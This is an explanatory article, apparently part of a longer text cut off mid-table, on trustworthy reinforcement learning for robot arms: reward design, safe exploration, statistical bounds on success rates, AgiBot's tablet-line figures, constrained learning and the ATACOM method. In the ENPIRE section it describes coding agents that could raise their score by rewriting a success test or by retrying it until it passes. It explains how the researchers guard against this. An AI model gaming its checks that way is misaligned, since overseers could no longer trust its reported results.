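# Trustworthy reinforcement learning for autonomous robots: what it requires beyond task performance

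## Reinforcement learning on robots and what trust adds to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers use this method on robots mainly for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as flipping an object in a pan or assembling tight-fitting parts.

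Researchers usually judge a robot trained with reinforcement learning by how often and how fast it completes its task. A factory that wants to run the robot beside its workers also needs to know whether the arm keeps to its speed limits, what it may try while learning, and whether anyone can check its behaviour before it starts work or find the cause when it fails. Work on trustworthy reinforcement learning tries to answer such questions.

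### The learning loop

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The task is delicate because slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted.

Learning runs in a loop of short steps. At each step the robot takes in a *state*, which consists of small camera images and readings from the arm. The *policy* is the learned function that turns the state into the robot's next action, and here it is a neural network. The *action* is a commanded movement of the gripper, which a conventional controller carries out. The robot then receives a *reward*, which is a positive number if the card sits fully in the slot and zero otherwise. To compute the reward, Luo and colleagues trained a second neural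 network to recognise success in the camera images, typically from about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These recognisers were generally more than 95 percent accurate, so the reward is a good but imperfect estimate of success.

The quantity that the robot learns to maximise is the *discounted return*, the total of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

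Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Chance affects every attempt, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many attempts. If success earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, seating a card at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, seating it at step 100 gives about 0.37, and never seating it gives 0. The robot can therefore raise its expected return by succeeding more often or sooner.

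To find better actions, the robot has to try some whose results it does not yet know, which researchers call *exploration*. The policy produces a spread of possible actions around a preferred one, and the robot draws from that spread. Actions that led to success become more likely on later attempts. An operator also gave the arm 20 to 30 demonstrations and took over with a hand-held controller when it went wrong. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm never learned to insert the card.

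After an hour and a half of training, the arm seated the card in all 100 trials, with a cycle time of 4.8 seconds. A policy trained to imitate the operator, with a comparable amount of human help, succeeded in 29 percent of trials and took 8.3 seconds.

Researchers normally report a robot's success rate and learning speed. The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task, whatever else happened during them. Learning speed is the training time needed to reach that rate, and a learning curve plots progress against that time. Where rewards arrive at every step, the curve often shows the return. *SERL* (2024), which describes an earlier software package for the same kind of training, reports that a robot learned to insert a peg in 19 minutes and succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts. The way success is measured has changed little since then. In the insertion tests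 of *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator counts an attempt as a success when the part is fully seated.

### Why a high return is not enough

A high return shows that the robot does well at whatever the reward measures. For the memory card, the reward measures only whether the card ends up in the slot. A failed attempt earns zero whether it ends gently beside the slot or cracks the board, and an insertion that scrapes the contacts earns as much as a clean one that takes the same time. Luo and colleagues report that the computer booted after the arm had assembled its parts, which is some evidence that the robot was gentle. It rules out serious damage to the components but doesn't show how hard the arm pressed.

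A more detailed reward narrows the gap but does not close it. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) scored their robot at every step for sideways alignment, rotation and depth, and subtracted points for large or abrupt movements. The reward has no term for contact force, even though the policy receives force readings from the fingertips. They therefore measured peak contact force separately, and found that policies with force feedback produced lower peak forces when the robot had a wrong estimate of the hole's position. A success rate alone would not have shown whether the force had fallen or risen.

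Averaging causes a different problem, because it can favour a policy with a much worse worst case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small example by Matthias Heger with two policies. Leaving aside a small term that both share, the first policy earns 311 on average and 44 in the worst case, while the second earns 310 both on average and in the worst case. A learner that maximises expected return picks the first, accepting an occasional result 266 points lower for an average gain of one point. That trade would be unacceptable if the low result stood for a crushed hand.

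Considering the worst-case return does not always help identify safer policies. García and Fernández describe a grid world in which the learner earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 everywhere else, including in dangerous squares, where the attempt ends. Every policy there has the same worst-case return, so this measure cannot distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. A method can reduce harm only if some part of its objective or constraints measures it. Many researchers therefore count harm in a separate safety cost and set a limit on its expected total.

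Exploration is riskier on a robot than in a board game, because a bad action can damage the machine or injure someone nearby. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". Luo and colleagues write that the controller under the policy must be safe enough for the learning algorithm to try random actions. They limited the targets that the controller would accept and had a person ready to take over. The figure of 100 successes out of 100 describes the policy after training, so it doesn't reflect the risks of exploration or these precautions.

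### Safety during learning and safety in use

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

The "and/or" makes this definition wide enough to include both a method that destroys robots in training but produces a careful policy and one that protects the robot throughout training but offers no assurance afterwards. García and Fernández found that most methods that change the learning objective are designed to produce a safe policy at the end, with little attention to how the robot explores. Many of those methods repeatedly lead the learner into dangerous situations before it starts to avoid them.

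That is a poor trade-off for physical robots. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) call for safety both during learning, because hardware failures are costly, and in the finished policy, because certification for work around people depends on it. They also keep the task goal separate from the safety constraints, so that good performance on one cannot make up for a violation of the other. They add that any guarantee can only come from the assumptions in the problem's formulation. For example, a proof that assumes a gripper carries at most two kilograms no longer applies when it carries three.

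*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five technical definitions of "safe". Under one, a robot is safe if it never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it must be able to return to every state it has visited, so that it can reverse any error. An arm that drops a card out of its reach may meet the first definition but not the second.

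It also matters where the learning happens, because that decides what a mistake can damage.

Mistakes in simulation cause no physical damage. Ma and colleagues trained their policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a real arm without further training. One policy succeeded in 95.0 percent of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not been trained on. The risk instead arises in the transfer to the real arm, because simulated results hold there only to the extent that simulated contact resembles real contact.

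Training on the real robot, as with the memory card, removes that mismatch. But every exploratory action then moves a real arm, so safety measures have to work from the first attempt, when the policy is at its worst.

Some robots also keep learning after deployment. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) treats this as essential for robots in unfamiliar surroundings, and warns that even a slight safety violation can be catastrophic. Learning at this stage needs its own assurance because, after an update, the robot no longer runs the policy that inspectors approved. Any exploration also happens during ordinary work, possibly around people who do not know that the robot is experimenting.

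Research has covered these phases unevenly. Gu and colleagues judged that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that did not account for safety.

### Four requirements beyond task performance

Trust in a learning robot, as opposed to satisfaction with its results, comes down to four requirements.

1. The robot stays within its safety limits. A safety limit is a condition on the robot's state or motion that must hold at every moment, such as a maximum joint speed or a minimum distance from a person. One breach is a failure, however good the average.

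2. The robot obeys its rules while it is still learning. This is the demand for safe exploration: the robot may try new actions, but only ones that keep it within the limits. Rules about order belong here too. If an arm must not release a part before a clamp has closed, that applies to the first training attempt as much as to the thousandth.

3. People can check the robot's behaviour before they use it. They need a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do, and some way to compare the policy with it. Neural networks make this hard. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, note how difficult it is to understand the way such networks reach their decisions, and call it unrealistic to expect anyone to verify every part of an autonomous system. In practice engineers have to choose which parts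 and which properties to check.

4. People can find out why the robot failed, and repair it. Diagnosis means tracing a failure to a component, an input or a training choice. Könighofer (2023), in *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts ordinary programmers, who test their code and fix the fault, with developers of learned policies, who test and then start training again from scratch. She proposes a cycle of training, testing and repair instead. Retraining may make a fault disappear, but it leaves the engineer without an explanation of what went wrong.

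Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the others. A robot can stay below its speed limit for a year and still be impossible to diagnose when it starts dropping parts. A policy that passes every check before use may have broken several grippers during training.

Other authors list different requirements. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, name robustness, safety and generalizability (the ability to cope with situations not included in training). Könighofer lists safety, accountability, explainability, robustness, correctness and fairness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, adds security and privacy. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) organises the subject by stage of a system's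 life cycle.

Authors disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Fairness is central to software that ranks job applicants but matters little for a robot arm that inserts memory cards, unless the arm's cameras recognise some people less reliably than others. Security is harder to set aside, because an intruder who can replace the policy can invalidate any check that engineers made beforehand. Robustness bears on all four requirements, because each holds only under certain conditions and somebody has to establish how far those conditions extend.

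### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

The standards that NIST cites define reliability and safety separately. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety means that the system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment.

Calling a learned policy "reliable" means little without stating the conditions it was tested under. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2020) reports that a policy trained on the real robot inserted a plug in every trial when the position was exact, but in only 32 percent of trials with a position error of ±2 mm and in none at ±3 mm. A simple scripted spiral search succeeded in every trial in all three settings.

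A robot can also be reliable but dangerous. An arm that seats every card on schedule meets the definition of reliability as long as it hasn't hit anyone, even if it swings through the space where a worker reaches for the next tray. Conversely, an arm that halts at the lightest touch may never hurt anyone but may also never finish an insertion.

Trustworthiness is broader than safety or reliability because it includes what other people can find out about the system. A robot arm might be safe and reliable while its operator has no evidence of this beyond a series of days without problems. NIST treats reliability as a necessary base for the other characteristics and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so an excellent success rate cannot make up for missing safety evidence. NIST also treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and *Towards Trustworthy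 Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes graded levels of it.

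## AgiBot's robots on a tablet line and what a success rate shows

A factory can supply far more evidence about a robot than a laboratory trial, because the robot repeats one job thousands of times beside people. One well-publicised example is Longcheer Technology's tablet line in Nanchang, China, which uses robots from AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023. Longcheer makes tablets and other devices for larger brands. AgiBot supplied almost all the published figures about the deployment.

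### From a pilot to the main line

AgiBot (2025) announced in November that it had deployed "real-world reinforcement learning", meaning training on the physical robot, on a pilot line at Longcheer, in what it called "near-production conditions". It claimed that robots learned new skills in tens of minutes and maintained a 100 percent task completion rate "over extended operation". The company did not name the task or say how many attempts or hours the rate covered. Trade coverage such as The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) attributed the claims to AgiBot and added no measurements.

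The robots now at Longcheer are G2 models, which have two arms on a wheeled base. They pick tablets off a moving conveyor, place them in test equipment and sort the good units from the defective ones. They started on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March 2026. In April AGIBOT (2026) reported up to 310 units an hour, a success rate of over 99 percent, more than 140 cumulative hours of operation and "downtime loss" below 4 percent. If "downtime loss" means lost working time, the robots could have been down for up to five and a half hours in 140 without affecting the success rate.

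Other April accounts give different success rates. In a newswire copy of the same announcement, AGIBOT (2026) claimed over 99.9 percent. Yi's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, gave a rate above 99.5 percent with "no major failure" for one eight-hour shift that the company broadcast live. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reported 2,283 tasks and no errors in that shift. These figures can all be true, since "over 99 percent" does not exclude 100. But the difference matters to anyone running the line, because over 2,283 tasks, 99 percent would mean about 23 failures and 99.9 percent about two.

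From 23 to 28 June AgiBot broadcast the line again, now with eight robots covering a whole inspection segment. Afterwards AGIBOT (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, a line output of 17,625 and a success rate of 99.99 percent.

In AgiBot's latest expansion, the company and the supplier Lens Technology plan to put dozens of G2 robots on smartphone-testing lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (November 2026). No long-term operating data from those lines exist yet. In April, AgiBot planned to have 100 robots on production lines by the third quarter of 2026, but Gasgoo's timeline ends with eight at Longcheer, so it's unclear from the timeline whether AgiBot reached 100.

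### Conflicting accounts of the June run

Reports differ on how long the robots worked in June. Zhang's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (2026) gives a working day of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., or 66 hours over six days, which fits the company's figure of "more than 64". A day before publishing that figure, AGIBOT (2026) had announced "approximately 100 cumulative hours". Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the run as "continuous 24/7", which would be 144 hours. Business Today's *17,625 tablets inspected in less than 3 days* reports that the robots worked continuously for more than 64 hours, while the Spanish news site OKDiario states that they did not run around the clock.

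Zhang's version is the most plausible. Eight robots sharing 64,828 tasks over 64 hours would each complete one about every 28 seconds. The operation takes about 20 seconds, so that leaves some waiting time. If the 64 hours were instead a total across all eight robots, each task would have taken less than four seconds. The schedule matters because engineers can clean, recalibrate or restart the robots overnight if the line stops every evening, though none of the reports covers whether they did.

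The meaning of the 99.99 percent is also unclear. AGIBOT calls it a task success rate, and there were about 3.7 tasks per tablet, but Zhang gives the same percentage after "more than 17,000 tablets". The rate implies about six failures if counted by task (four to nine, allowing for rounding) and about two if counted by tablet. The Shanghai government's account also reports a 100 percent success rate at telling good products from defective ones, which may be a separate measure.

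Zhang describes one failure early in the broadcast, when a robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and someone had to intervene by hand. The robot reported the fault, switched to another station and was working again about two minutes later. AgiBot evidently counted the incident, because the success rate briefly fell to around 99.96 percent, which matches one failure in 2,500 tasks.

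A six-day broadcast is harder to stage than an edited video, and the public could see at least one fault in this one. But AGIBOT (2026) announced that the broadcast would run on the company's own X and YouTube channels, and none of the reports cites an outside auditor or an independent count. Longcheer's managers vouch for the robots, but their company is a partner in the project. Gasgoo points out that the public material does not show how long recovery takes after a fault or how many support engineers the robots need.

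### What reinforcement learning contributed

AgiBot has become less specific about reinforcement learning as its deployments have grown. Its November 2025 announcement was entirely about the method. In April the company credited "simulation-based validation, RL, and on-device intelligence", without explaining which movements the robots had learned or how. Its June summary does not mention reinforcement learning.

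Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told reporters in June that every new application still needs pre-training and post-training by algorithm engineers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the robots learn a skill in tens of minutes, unless that claim covers only the last stage of training. CnTechPost links the fast installation to Genie Sim 3.0, AgiBot's software for building a simulated copy of a production line.

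In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), researchers from AgiBot and elsewhere trained a shared policy on 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks, including restocking groceries. They pooled data from the robots' own attempts and from human corrections, used it to improve the policy, and sent the new version back to the robots. This shows that AgiBot can run reinforcement learning on a fleet, but it is not evidence that the tablet line works this way.

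The 99.99 percent success rate therefore describes a whole system of robots, software, test equipment and engineers. According to Zhang, a joint team fixed about 60 issues between the first installation and the broadcast. Some were sensor misreadings that led to robot collisions. Others were mismatched communication protocols that lost commands, which retraining a policy would not have fixed. A high success rate for the system is also weak evidence about any learned policy inside it.

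### Training with people in the loop

The published research behind such systems is easier to examine. AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, was lead author on the memory-card experiment, and the company presents his work as the foundation of its system. That experiment used HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning).

In HIL-SERL, the operator steps in when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it cannot recover. The software keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's own attempts in another, and adds corrections to both. Each training step draws equally from the two stores, so the few corrections strongly influence what the policy learns. Luo and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If operators keep steering the robot all the way to success, the algorithm overestimates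 how good the robot's situation was, and training can become unstable.

They also tested how much the corrections matter. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, one arm inserted the memory card in 48 percent of trials, and two arms working together never fitted the car dashboard panel. With corrections, the robot succeeded in every trial of both tasks. Flipping an object in a pan, which is mostly one fast movement, reached 100 percent without corrections. The corrections therefore mattered on tasks where the robot must keep adjusting to what it sees.

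Human corrections do not always improve a policy. *BEE* (2026) presents a related method for robots that start from a large pre-trained model. In its experiments, one competing method trained the policy to imitate the operator's corrections, and the policy performed worse afterward than before.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, divided training into three stages:

1. Imitation learning. People controlled the robot remotely to give an average of 115 demonstrations per task, and the policy learned to copy them.
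2. Offline reinforcement learning. The robot tried the task about 566 times, in batches, and the algorithm improved the policy from the recordings. It limited how far each update could change the policy and used an estimate of the new version's performance to decide whether to accept it.
3. Online reinforcement learning. The robot made about 434 more attempts, with updates based on fresh experience, to remove the rare failures that remained.

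The stronger of two imitation methods had an average success rate of 67.8 percent across eight tasks, including pouring, folding boxes and loading an orange juicer. The average rose to 91.8 percent after the offline stage and 100 percent after the online stage. Collecting all the training data took just under 100 hours.

For seven of the eight tasks, a person decided when the robot had succeeded and pressed a key to give it a reward of 1. The robot also lost small amounts of reward for taking longer or moving jerkily. It received zero for the outcome if it ran out of time or if the operator stopped the attempt early for safety.

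### What a run without failures proves

Lei and colleagues report 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. Suppose that a robot fails each attempt with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A standard way to put an upper bound on p is to find the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

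For 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. If the robot failed more often than that, 1,000 trials with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. The trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent, but they do not show that the robot fails that often.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
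|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Complete shelf assembly, Luo and colleagues |
| 50 | 5.8% | One policy on one task, typically, Lei and colleagues |
| 100 | 3.0% | Memory card insertion, Luo and colleagues |
| 250 | 1.2% | Towel folding, Lei and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | All trials pooled, Lei and colleagues |
| 2,283 | 0.13% | One factory shift in April, CnTechPost |

A failure rate of 0.3 percent would be excellent in most laboratories, but on a line that handles 310 tablets an hour, it would mean nearly one failure an hour. It takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

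Even the 0.3 percent bound needs careful interpretation, because the 1,000 trials combine eight tasks and two versions of the policy, a slower one that builds each action in ten small steps and a faster one that produces it in a single step. Most combinations of task and version had only 50 trials. A policy that fails to fold one box in 20 would still fold 50 in a row about 8 percent of the time. The pooled bound applies to the average across this mix of trials, so a customer who wants boxes folded should use a bound calculated from the box-folding trials alone.

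Lei and colleagues also did not test the faster policy on removing oranges from the juicer. It made abrupt movements during that task, so they left it out "for safety". The decision was sensible, but it means the perfect record excludes a case they considered too risky to run.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are on a real robot. A loose camera or a change in the light can cause a whole run of failures, so 1,000 attempts in one good week may provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones. The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested. Without retraining, the RL-100 towel-folding policy succeeded in 80 percent of trials with a towel of unfamiliar shape. With a different container, the pouring policy succeeded in 60 percent of trials even after extra training. The block-pushing and bowling policies still succeeded every time on a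 different surface, but success at block-pushing fell to 80 percent when other objects cluttered the workspace. In a shopping mall, a juicing robot served customers for about seven hours without a failure.

AgiBot's June run is much larger and includes failures, so it needs a different calculation. If six of 64,828 independent tasks failed, the true failure rate could reasonably be between one in 30,000 and one in 5,000. That is a strong result for this line and these tablets, provided that AgiBot counted every failure.

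### What the figures leave out

Six failures might be six tablets slightly out of place, or five misplaced tablets and a damaged machine. The only failures described publicly are the stacked tablets. AgiBot's two main announcements about the tablet line cover production in some detail but hardly cover safety.

| Measure | AGIBOT, April 2026 | AGIBOT, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | Over 140 hours | Over 64 hours |
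| Output | Up to 310 units an hour | 17,625 in total |
| Task success | Over 99% | 99.99% |
| Downtime | Below 4% | Not given |
| Human interventions | "Minimal", no count | Not given |
| Protective stops | Not given | Not given |
| Near misses | Not given | Not given |
| Behaviour during training | Not given | Not given |

A protective stop is an automatic halt to prevent injury, after which work can resume. If a robot stops because a worker's hand is in the way and then finishes the task, the attempt still counts as a success. Frequent stops would suggest that people and robots keep getting in each other's way. If there are no stops, the layout could be good or the sensors could be missing people, so the number of stops needs context too.

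Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a robot arm passing close to someone's head. They usually do not show up in the result of a task. They are also more common than injuries, so engineers can use them to find hazards before anyone is hurt.

Human interventions can inflate a success rate. An operator who straightens a crooked tablet just before the robot grasps it may turn a failure into a success. Luo and colleagues saw this effect in their own comparison, where many attempts succeeded while an operator kept correcting an imitation policy during training. They warned that the policy's true success rate was probably lower than the curve showed, so they also plotted the intervention rate, the share of time steps in an attempt when a person had control. For HIL-SERL it fell to zero by the end of training. *BEE* also lists an intervention figure beside each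 success rate. A factory could easily publish the same number, since it only has to log when someone takes over or touches the robot's work.

The last omission is what happened while the robots were learning. The collisions Zhang mentions happened sometime between the first installation and the broadcast. AgiBot has not published how many there were, whether anyone was nearby, or whether a learning policy was in control at the time.

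### Who decides what counts as success

Every success rate depends on how success is defined. In most of the RL-100 tasks, a person pressed a key to mark a success, while HIL-SERL used a neural network trained to recognize success from examples people supplied. AgiBot has not published a definition of success for its tablet line.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave much of this job to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. People recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. The agents then wrote a program that labels an attempt as a success or a failure, and used feedback from people to make it faster and more accurate. For inserting a pin, the program checks the visual alignment, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. For threading a zip tie, it uses two cameras, because a strap that passes beside the hole can appear to go through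 it from a single view.

The agents next used this test to improve the robot's policy without human help. They reached a 99 percent success rate on several tasks, including organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. This saves a great deal of labour, but it makes errors in the test matter more, because training pushes the policy towards whatever passes. If the test counts a badly seated pin as a success, the robot may learn to seat pins badly while its measured success rate goes up.

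Xiao and colleagues do not let the agents edit the reward test, the reset routine or the safety limits once policy training begins, so an agent cannot raise its score by rewriting the test. The policy can still exploit a mistake already in the test, so the 99 percent figure would be more convincing if people separately checked attempts that the agents had not seen.

A success rate depends on the rules for counting as well as on the test. Xiao and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. They argue, reasonably, that recovering from an error is a useful skill in itself. But if a robot had eight independent tries and succeeded on each only 44 percent of the time, it would still reach 99 percent. Real retries are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but a factory does need to know the number of tries, especially if a failed one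 can scratch the part.

For pin insertion, the agents also had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A policy that fails once in 50 attempts on average has a 36 percent chance of passing that test. If an agent may repeat the test until it passes, even a mediocre policy will eventually pass, and the confidence bound for 50 trials no longer applies.

In ENPIRE, breaking a safety limit ends the attempt and counts as a failure, which at least gives the agents a reason to avoid violations. But the 99 percent success rate doesn't show whether the other 1 percent of attempts broke a safety limit or failed harmlessly. A separate safety cost would distinguish the two.

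### The case for judging robots by performance

There is a good argument for putting performance first, because running a robot for many hours tests its sensors, software, grippers and surroundings together and can expose faults that nobody thought to specify. The team at Longcheer found about 60 issues this way. A mathematical proof about a policy would not have revealed that two machines used incompatible communication protocols. Li Long said he hoped every problem would appear during the broadcast, because each one brought large-scale deployment closer.

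Task failures can also be dangerous. When the two tablets stacked up, a person had to step in, and every such intervention brings someone close to a machine that has just malfunctioned. People have fewer reasons to approach a robot that reliably finishes its work.

People also won't trust a robot merely because it is cautious. Li noted that one malfunction can disrupt a production line with dozens of workers. A robot that stops whenever it is uncertain would soon be useless there, even with a good safety record. For a factory manager, 64,828 tasks at the line's pace are better evidence of usefulness than careful demonstrations.

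Operating hours provide evidence only about events that are recorded and frequent enough to occur in that time. Suppose the robots injured nobody in the 64 hours of the June run. By the same calculation as before, this rules out only injury rates higher than about one every 21 hours. Even a rate slightly below that would be unacceptable, and the failure rates that standards require of safety functions are several orders of magnitude lower. More hours would help, but no factory could run the robots long enough to demonstrate such a low rate before letting people near them.

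Each change to the policy also makes earlier evidence less relevant. Yi reports that a G2 needs less than four hours of retraining for a new tablet model. Even at the June line's pace of about 1,000 tasks an hour, the retrained robots would have to run for about 30 hours without a failure to show that they fail less than once in 10,000 tasks.

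## A robot arm that learns air hockey without breaking its safety limits

A group led from the Technical University of Darmstadt trained a robot arm to play air hockey while restricting the movements its actions could produce. The more usual way to make a robot learn to avoid harm is to limit the total penalty it may incur for unsafe behavior. Both methods aim to prevent failures, which counting them afterwards, as AgiBot did on the tablet line, cannot do.

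### A budget for harm

A *Markov decision process* is the mathematical form of the learning loop. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state from the current state and action. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the robot also receives a safety cost at every step, and the designer sets a budget d for the total cost of an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. The problem is then to

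maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, R(π) is its expected return and C(π) is its expected total cost.

Many algorithms solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price on cost. They combine the two goals into one quantity,

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

and alternate between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

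Here η controls how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls while the robot is under it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves time worth 7.5 in reward but scrapes some shelves, causing 5 units of damage per episode. The detour causes none. The limit on average damage is 1 unit per episode, η is 0.1, and the penalty per unit of damage, λ, starts at zero. The robot does better with the shortcut while 5λ is less than 7.5, that is, until λ reaches 1.5. Each round of training with the shortcut raises λ by 0.4, so the robot scrapes the shelves for four rounds before the detour becomes the better choice. λ then falls by 0.1 a round until the shortcut is better again. Over time the average damage stays near the limit, but every round with the shortcut causes five times the permitted amount.

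Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty for unsafe behavior only after the robot has behaved unsafely. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) states that these methods ensure safety only in the long run and may be dangerous during training.

A policy that meets the budget may still be unacceptable. With a budget of 1, one policy might incur a cost of 1 in every episode, perhaps from a light scrape. Another might incur no cost in 99 percent of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest, perhaps from a collision with a person. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy the constraint equally well.

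One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead of all episodes. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes WCSAC, an algorithm that does this. Over the worst 5 percent of episodes, the scraping policy still averages a cost of 1, but the dangerous policy averages 20, so a limit of 1 would now rule it out. But the learner has to estimate that average from rare events, and it may have to experience some of them first.

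### What Safety Gym found

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for measuring how well learning robots respect safety constraints during training. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that training would shift from simulation to the real world, because simulators cannot capture everything that matters there. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration.

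The simulated robots perform tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing a box, and receive a cost when they do something unsafe, such as running into clutter. Ray and colleagues tested ordinary algorithms, versions of them with a Lagrange multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO restricts how far each update can change the policy and chooses updates that should keep the expected cost near or below a set limit. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms easily solved the simplest environments but could not solve the hardest. Ray and colleagues concluded that success would take "stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms", as quoted in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

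The same survey states that CPO maintains safety throughout training, but later experiments in Safety Gym contradict this. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that both CPO and a Lagrangian method broke the constraint during training and even after their performance had levelled off. The 2021 paper on action planning attributes CPO's violations to approximation errors, which would explain how it can fail in practice despite its theoretical guarantee.

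In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO and another algorithm needed about 1.5 million training steps to satisfy the constraints when there were more obstacles than in the original tasks. At 50 actions a second, that would take a robot more than eight hours. The paper's algorithm, CERL, learns a model of how the environment behaves, and was the only one tested that stayed safe throughout.

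Later work made the tests stricter and broader. Earlier experiments allowed an expected cost of 25 per episode. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the budget to zero on the box-pushing tasks, where earlier methods tended to run into obstacles or get stuck. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) includes both navigation tasks and tasks with speed limits, and compares different implementations of the same algorithm. In one comparison, CPO's ratio of average reward to average cost was 0.56 with the benchmark's own code but 0.27 and 0.17 with two other packages. Published rankings of safe algorithms may therefore partly reflect differences in implementation.

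*GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and aims to provide a common platform that researchers can extend. The safe-control-gym benchmark in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* compares reinforcement learning with methods from control engineering, an older field that uses mathematical models to steer machines. The penalty mechanism still has problems. *CSPO* (2026) tests a new algorithm on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, aiming to reduce oscillation around the budget and speed up recovery after exceeding it.

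### Building the limits into the actions

The joints of a real robot arm must never pass their limits, and engineers know exactly where those limits are. Puze Liu, Davide Tateo, Haitham Bou-Ammar and Jan Peters used this knowledge in a method called ATACOM, short for "Acting on the TAngent space of the COnstraint Manifold". Many other methods replace or block the policy's action if it is unsafe. ATACOM lets the policy choose any action and translates it into a movement that respects the limits.

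Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), the researchers' account for general readers, compares this to moving on the surface of a sphere. A point stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is always tangent to the surface, in any direction. ATACOM turns the safety limits into such a surface.

For example, if a mallet moves along a straight rail and the edge of the table is at x = 1 metre, the limit on its position is x − 1 ≤ 0.

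1. Turn the inequality into an equation by adding a *slack variable* μ, which cannot be negative: x − 1 + μ = 0. In this example μ is simply the distance left before the edge. The pairs (x, μ) that satisfy the equation form a line. With several joints and limits they form a curved surface, the constraint manifold.
2. Give the slack its own rule of motion. It changes at the rate α(μ)v, where v is an artificial control input and α is a function that equals zero when μ is zero. The slack therefore slows down as it shrinks and never reaches zero in finite time.
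3. Require the equation to keep holding. The mallet's velocity u and the rate of change of the slack must then cancel out: u + α(μ)v = 0.
4. Let the policy choose only how far to move in the direction that satisfies this condition. If the policy's action is a, the mallet's velocity is

u = −a · α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²)

A negative a moves the mallet towards the edge. Suppose that α(μ) = 10μ, with μ in metres, and the policy pushes towards the edge as hard as it can:

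| Distance to the edge | Speed as a share of the policy's command |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 99.5% |
| 10 cm | 71% |
| 1 cm | 10% |
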